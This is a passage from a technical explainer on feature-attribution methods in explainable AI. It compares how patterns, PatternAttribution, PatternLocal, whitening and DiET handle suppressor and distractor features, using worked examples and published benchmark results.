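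Most of these remedies aim to give suppressors no importance, so they help readers locate the signal but don't help a technician find out which sensors a classifier depends on.

### Patterns in place of weights

The simplest remedy is to show a linear model's pattern instead of its weights. In the two-feature example with a noise correlation of 0.8, only feature 1 holds the signal and the best filter is (1, −0.8). The signal is +1 or −1, so it adds 1 to the variance of feature 1, and the covariance table of the data has the rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying this table by the filter gives

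(2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8) = (1.36, 0)

The suppressor drops out because the filter subtracts just enough of feature 2 to make the output uncorrelated with that feature. If a model subtracts the wrong amount, the correction is incomplete or even harmful, as the next table shows.

| Filter | Feature 2's share of the weights | Feature 2's share of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.8) | 44% | 0% |
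| (1, −0.5) | 33% | 16% |
| (1, 0) | 0% | 29% |

The model in the last row ignores feature 2, and its weights correctly show this. Its pattern still marks feature 2, because the noise in that feature rises and falls with the noise that the model did not remove from feature 1. A pattern can therefore mark a feature that is neither informative nor used by the model. This error was small in the 2013 simulations of brain recordings, where even imperfect filters had patterns that closely matched the true one.

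Patterns are also useful for editing what a network represents. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that removing the filter's direction from a network's activity removes only the information that one detector uses, while removing the pattern's direction removes the linear information itself. In the two-feature example, a new classifier can still reach 68% accuracy after the filter's direction, (1, −0.8), is removed from the data. Removing the pattern's direction, (1, 0), leaves only feature 2, and accuracy falls to chance.

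Pahde and colleagues found in simulated activity that as the distractor's direction changed, a classifier's weights turned away from the concept's direction, while the pattern did not change. They add that such weights can also depend on the random seed and on how strongly large weights are penalized, especially when data are scarce.

A linear model has only one pattern for the whole data set, so it can't show where the frog is in a particular picture. Patterns also measure each feature separately. Martin and Haufe point out that such measures give no importance to either feature in an XOR task.

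### Patterns in deep networks

PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues proposed in 2017, extend the idea to deep networks and single images. To compute a gradient, software works back from the output to the input, multiplying by the weights of each layer. PatternNet makes the same backward pass with each neuron's pattern in place of its weights and returns an image of the signal the network detected. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern, uses these products for the backward pass, and returns a heat map.

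For the heartbeat recording, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), so their elementwise product is (1, 0). When the brain signal is 1, PatternAttribution returns the map (1, 0) whatever the heartbeat. By contrast, weight times value gave (4, −3) for one heartbeat and (−2, 3) for another.

Most neurons in these networks return zero when their weighted sum, y, is negative. Such a neuron has to cancel distractors only in the inputs that activate it, and those inputs may contain different distractors from the rest. Kindermans and colleagues therefore compute separate patterns for active and inactive neurons. The pattern for the active case is

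a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]·E[y])

where E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive y and E is the average over all inputs. The numerator resembles a covariance between the inputs and y, and the denominator scales the pattern so that w·a₊ = 1. If the inputs depend on y in the same linear way in both cases, the formula gives the ordinary pattern. An inactive neuron passes nothing back, so the maps need only a₊. Fitting the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics cards, after which each map costs about as much as a gradient. The method covers only networks built from linear layers, this type of neuron and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area.

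To test the maps, Kindermans and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Starting with the highest-scoring patch, they replaced up to 100 patches, about a sixth of the image, with their average colours. They recorded how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer fell. PatternAttribution with separate patterns made confidence fall fastest, by a large margin. With a single pattern for each neuron, it did worse than a method based on the raw weights and better only than a random order. This is surprising because single patterns had captured much more of each neuron's signal than the weights did. Evidently, good estimates for individual neurons don't guarantee a good map of the whole network.

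Like pixel flipping, this test can reward a method for marking suppressors, so it can't show whether the maps contain fewer false positives.

The large margin also depended on which methods were compared. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, repeated the test with VGG-16 on all 50,000 validation images and included more methods. PatternAttribution beat integrated gradients, but did only about as well as four methods that don't use patterns, including guided backpropagation and a version of SmoothGrad.

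Schwarzenberg and Castle also showed that PatternAttribution, like gradient saliency, gives every feature a score of zero where a model's output is flat. To address this, they used integrated gradients but replaced the gradient at each point with PatternAttribution. This hybrid performed best in their test on photographs.

For a linear model, the hybrid multiplies each integrated-gradients score by the pattern's entry for that feature. The two heartbeat maps (4, −3) and (−2, 3) then become (4, 0) and (−2, 0). The heart sensor correctly gets a score of zero, but the brain sensor's score still includes the heartbeat, so it has the wrong sign in the second map.

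A more serious problem is that PatternAttribution's maps depend very little on the end of the network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, gave the last layer of VGG-16 random weights and found that the map hardly changed, apart from its sign. An accurate map should change more than that, though it might well still mark many of the same places, as Binder and colleagues have argued. The last layer is where the network separates one class from another, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain why the network classified an image as "cat" rather than "dog".

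The cause appears to be the multiplication by the covariance that removes suppressors. It also turns every pattern towards the direction in which the data vary most. In the two-feature example, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their patterns, (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), are only 30 degrees apart. Sixt and colleagues found that in almost every layer of VGG-16, the patterns were more than six times as strong in one direction as in the next strongest. After a backward pass through several such layers, the scores can end up pointing nearly the same way wherever they started. Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens for methods that multiply only by non-negative numbers, but for PatternAttribution they had only measurements and partial arguments.

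The results of XAI-TRIS fit this account. Clark and colleagues found that PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and outperformed all the other methods on the XOR task, but did worse when the shapes moved. They suggest that the two methods learn the complete signal, meaning the shapes of both classes. In the linear and XOR tasks, the correct map marks the positions of both shapes in every image. A method could therefore get a perfect score by returning the same map each time, but not when the shapes move, because each image then needs a different map.

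### Patterns near a single input

PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues proposed in 2025, computes a new pattern for every input it explains:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the input, using LIME, SHAP or the gradient. Its weights are w.
2. Take inputs from the training data, give more influence to those close to the input being explained, and compute the linear model's output, ỹ = w·x, for each.
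3. Divide each feature's covariance with ỹ by the variance of ỹ plus a constant, λ, which keeps the result stable when few inputs are nearby.

If λ is zero and all training inputs count equally, step 3 is the ordinary pattern formula, applied to weights that describe the network only near this input. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ instead of the true answer because using the true answer would explain the task rather than the model.

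They illustrate the method with the three-feature XOR task, x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d), where the ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The gradient of this product is

(s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂)

Suppose s₁ is 2 and s₂ is −1. The gradient is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x₃ gets half of the importance. If s₁, s₂ and d each have variance 1, the rows of the covariance table are (2, −1, 1), (−1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Multiplying the table by the gradient gives (−1, 2, 0), so the suppressor's score falls to zero while the other two features keep their scores. An ordinary pattern would miss both features, but the weights here come from a model of the network near one input, where each feature affects the output.

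This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, and giving nearby inputs more influence changes those covariances. Suppose the features are Gaussian and an input's influence falls off with distance as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The suppressor then still gets 33% of the importance, compared with the 50% that the gradient gives it. Its share shrinks as the explanation becomes less local, reaching 9% at a standard deviation of 3.

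Gjølbye and colleagues report XAI-TRIS results mainly for the fully connected network. PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on the XOR task, and its scores there stayed stable when smoothed noise replaced white noise. It also did much better than other attribution methods on moving shapes, but with smoothed noise the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, which don't use the model, matched or beat it on that task.

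Removing suppressors can't be the only reason for PatternLocal's good scores. Gjølbye and colleagues observed that, in their example maps, its advantage over other methods was clearest on white noise, which contains no suppressors. Part of the gain may come from averaging over many training images, which would smooth out errors in the local weights.

They then tested the method on brain scans with artificial lesions, using a convolutional network. With 16,384 pixels and only 2,500 training images, they couldn't reliably estimate a pattern for single pixels, so they used superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar brightness. The table shows two error measures, and lower is better for both. The distance is the earth mover's distance from the correct map, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The last two columns keep only scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

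| Method | Distance, all scores | Importance outside lesions, all scores | Distance, top scores | Importance outside lesions, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient saliency | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME and worse than the gradient methods and even the edge filter. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to count only the top scores, since people often look only at the most important areas. With only those scores included, PatternLocal had the smallest distance. Integrated gradients still put less of its importance outside the lesions on average, but its results varied widely from slice to slice.

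The threshold may also favour superpixel methods in the distance measure. Each slice has three to five lesions, and a method that scores single pixels may have only a few pixels left above 0.9. Even if those pixels all lie inside one lesion, their importance has to move a long way to cover the other lesions. PatternLocal kept 2.5 superpixels per slice on average.

Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each adjustable method by trying 200 combinations of settings and keeping the one whose maps came closest to the correct ones on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while gradient saliency and DeepLIFT had none. Someone explaining a real model has no correct maps to tune against, so PatternLocal might do worse in practice.

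The method also needs representative training data near each input, and it assumes that the same pixel shows roughly the same thing in different images. Gjølbye and colleagues say this assumption suits standardised medical scans but may fail for ordinary photographs.

### Whitening the inputs

Suppressors exist because features are correlated, so another remedy is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tested this on images of 8 by 8 pixels from XAI-TRIS. Whitening replaces the features with mixtures of them that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and the study compared four of them with a related technique:

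- Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation treat all pixels together and keep each new feature close to one original pixel, so the scores can still form a map.
- Cholesky whitening goes through the pixels in order. It leaves the direction of the first one unchanged and removes from each later pixel whatever the earlier ones predict.
- Partial regression, which isn't strictly a whitening method, removes from each pixel whatever all the other pixels predict.

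The researchers trained a new model for each transform and each task, then applied sixteen attribution methods. The three transforms that treat all pixels together raised the average score on smoothed noise, across methods and tasks, almost to the level for white noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. The improvement varied between attribution methods, and some did not benefit consistently.

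In theory the order is different. The study worked out the best weights for two features after each transform. The results for three transforms follow, with a noise correlation of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1 in each feature.

| Transform | Weight of feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Feature 2's share of gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 44% |
| Cholesky | 0.69 | 41% |
| Sphering | 0.37 | 27% |
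| Partial regression | 0 | 0% |

Symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation also left some weight on feature 2. Only partial regression, one of the two weaker transforms in the experiments, removed the suppressor completely.

Partial regression succeeds here because it replaces feature 1 with x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is exactly the output of the best filter. The subtraction now happens during data preparation instead of in the model. The map marks only "feature 1", but that feature is now a mixture of both original ones. If the heart sensor came loose, accuracy would fall to 78%, as it did before the transform. The other transforms in this example also change only the labels on the scores, because the best linear model computes the same function of the original data after any of them.

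In an image, partial regression subtracts from each pixel a combination of all the others, including those in the shape. It can therefore remove part of the signal along with the noise, and what remains of a background pixel can still contain some signal. This would explain why the exact result for two features doesn't carry over to images. According to the study, whitening also has to mix informative and uninformative parts when there are more independent sources of signal and noise than features. None of the transforms removes non-linear dependence.

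Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the features. If it started with feature 2 in the example, it would also replace feature 1 with a multiple of x₁ − 0.8x₂ and remove the suppressor. The experiments used one of the 64! possible orders, row by row from the top left corner, so another order might have worked better.

The other three transforms may have done well for a simpler reason than the loss of suppressors. Whitening a smooth image strengthens the differences between neighbouring pixels, much as an edge filter does, which makes a sharp-edged shape easier to see. Attribution methods that mark whatever stands out would then do better. Applying an edge filter to the images before training would be a useful comparison.

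Whitening also doesn't help explain a model already in use. The map describes a new model trained on the whitened data, and a non-linear network may learn a different solution from the original model's.

### Retraining the model to ignore what it doesn't need

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* also changes the model, but starts from the one to be explained. It argues that erasing an irrelevant part of an image, such as the sky behind a camel, can change a network's output simply because the network wasn't trained on such images. This makes the sky look important. The paper proposes distractor erasure tuning (DiET), which trains the network to give the same answer with the sky erased.

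Nobody tells the method which parts are irrelevant, so it has to find them as it goes. It begins with a copy of the trained network and a mask for each image that keeps every pixel, and then repeats these steps:

1. Keep the network fixed and shrink each mask as far as possible while the network's output for the masked image stays close to its output for the full image.
2. Round the mask so that it either keeps or erases each pixel, erasing more in every round.
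3. Keep the masks fixed and adjust the network so that masked and full images give the same output. A second condition keeps its output for full images close to the original network's.

During training, a plain colour near the average of the data set replaces the erased pixels. The final masks are the explanations. They consist of blocks instead of single pixels, partly to make them easier to read.

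DiET did well on the two tests where the standard methods had struggled. On the moving digits, its overlap with the correct pixels was 0.46, compared with 0.39 for FullGrad. On the X-rays, it was 0.82, compared with 0.53. B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to interpret, matched DiET on the digits at 0.47, but the researchers could not get them to train on the X-rays.

The researchers also trained networks to classify correctly while their gradients pointed to a meaningless area in the corner of the image. On the X-rays, FullGrad's score for the manipulated network fell to 0.004, while DiET still scored 0.63.

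The retrained networks gave the same answers as the originals for at least 99% of the unmasked images in each data set, but this agreement was measured only on images like those in training. When the researchers added strong Gaussian noise to the digits, the retrained network classified 61% correctly and the original only 18%. A map of the retrained network may therefore be a poor guide to how the original would fail on unfamiliar images.

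DiET needs access to the model and its training data, but not the labels. In one test on digits, retraining with 1,500 unlabelled images worked almost as well as retraining with the full training set until the masks erased nearly all the image. The theory behind the method also assumes an ideal classifier and a signal without redundant parts. If either of two features is enough to give the answer, the smallest mask keeps only one.

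The DiET paper defines the signal as the smallest set of pixels that predicts the answer as well as the whole image does, provided that the remaining pixels carry no information about the answer. This definition is the main limitation for structured noise. In the heartbeat recording, both sensors together predict better than the brain sensor alone, so the heart sensor counts as part of the signal, and a perfect result from DiET would mark it.

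DiET thus remedies maps that mark separate distractors, but not maps that mark suppressors. The distractors in its tests were mostly outside the signal, so the results don't show what would happen with smooth noise that runs underneath a shape. The masks might keep the surrounding pixels that the network uses to subtract the noise. Or the retraining might teach the network to do without those pixels, which would give a cleaner map but a less accurate model.
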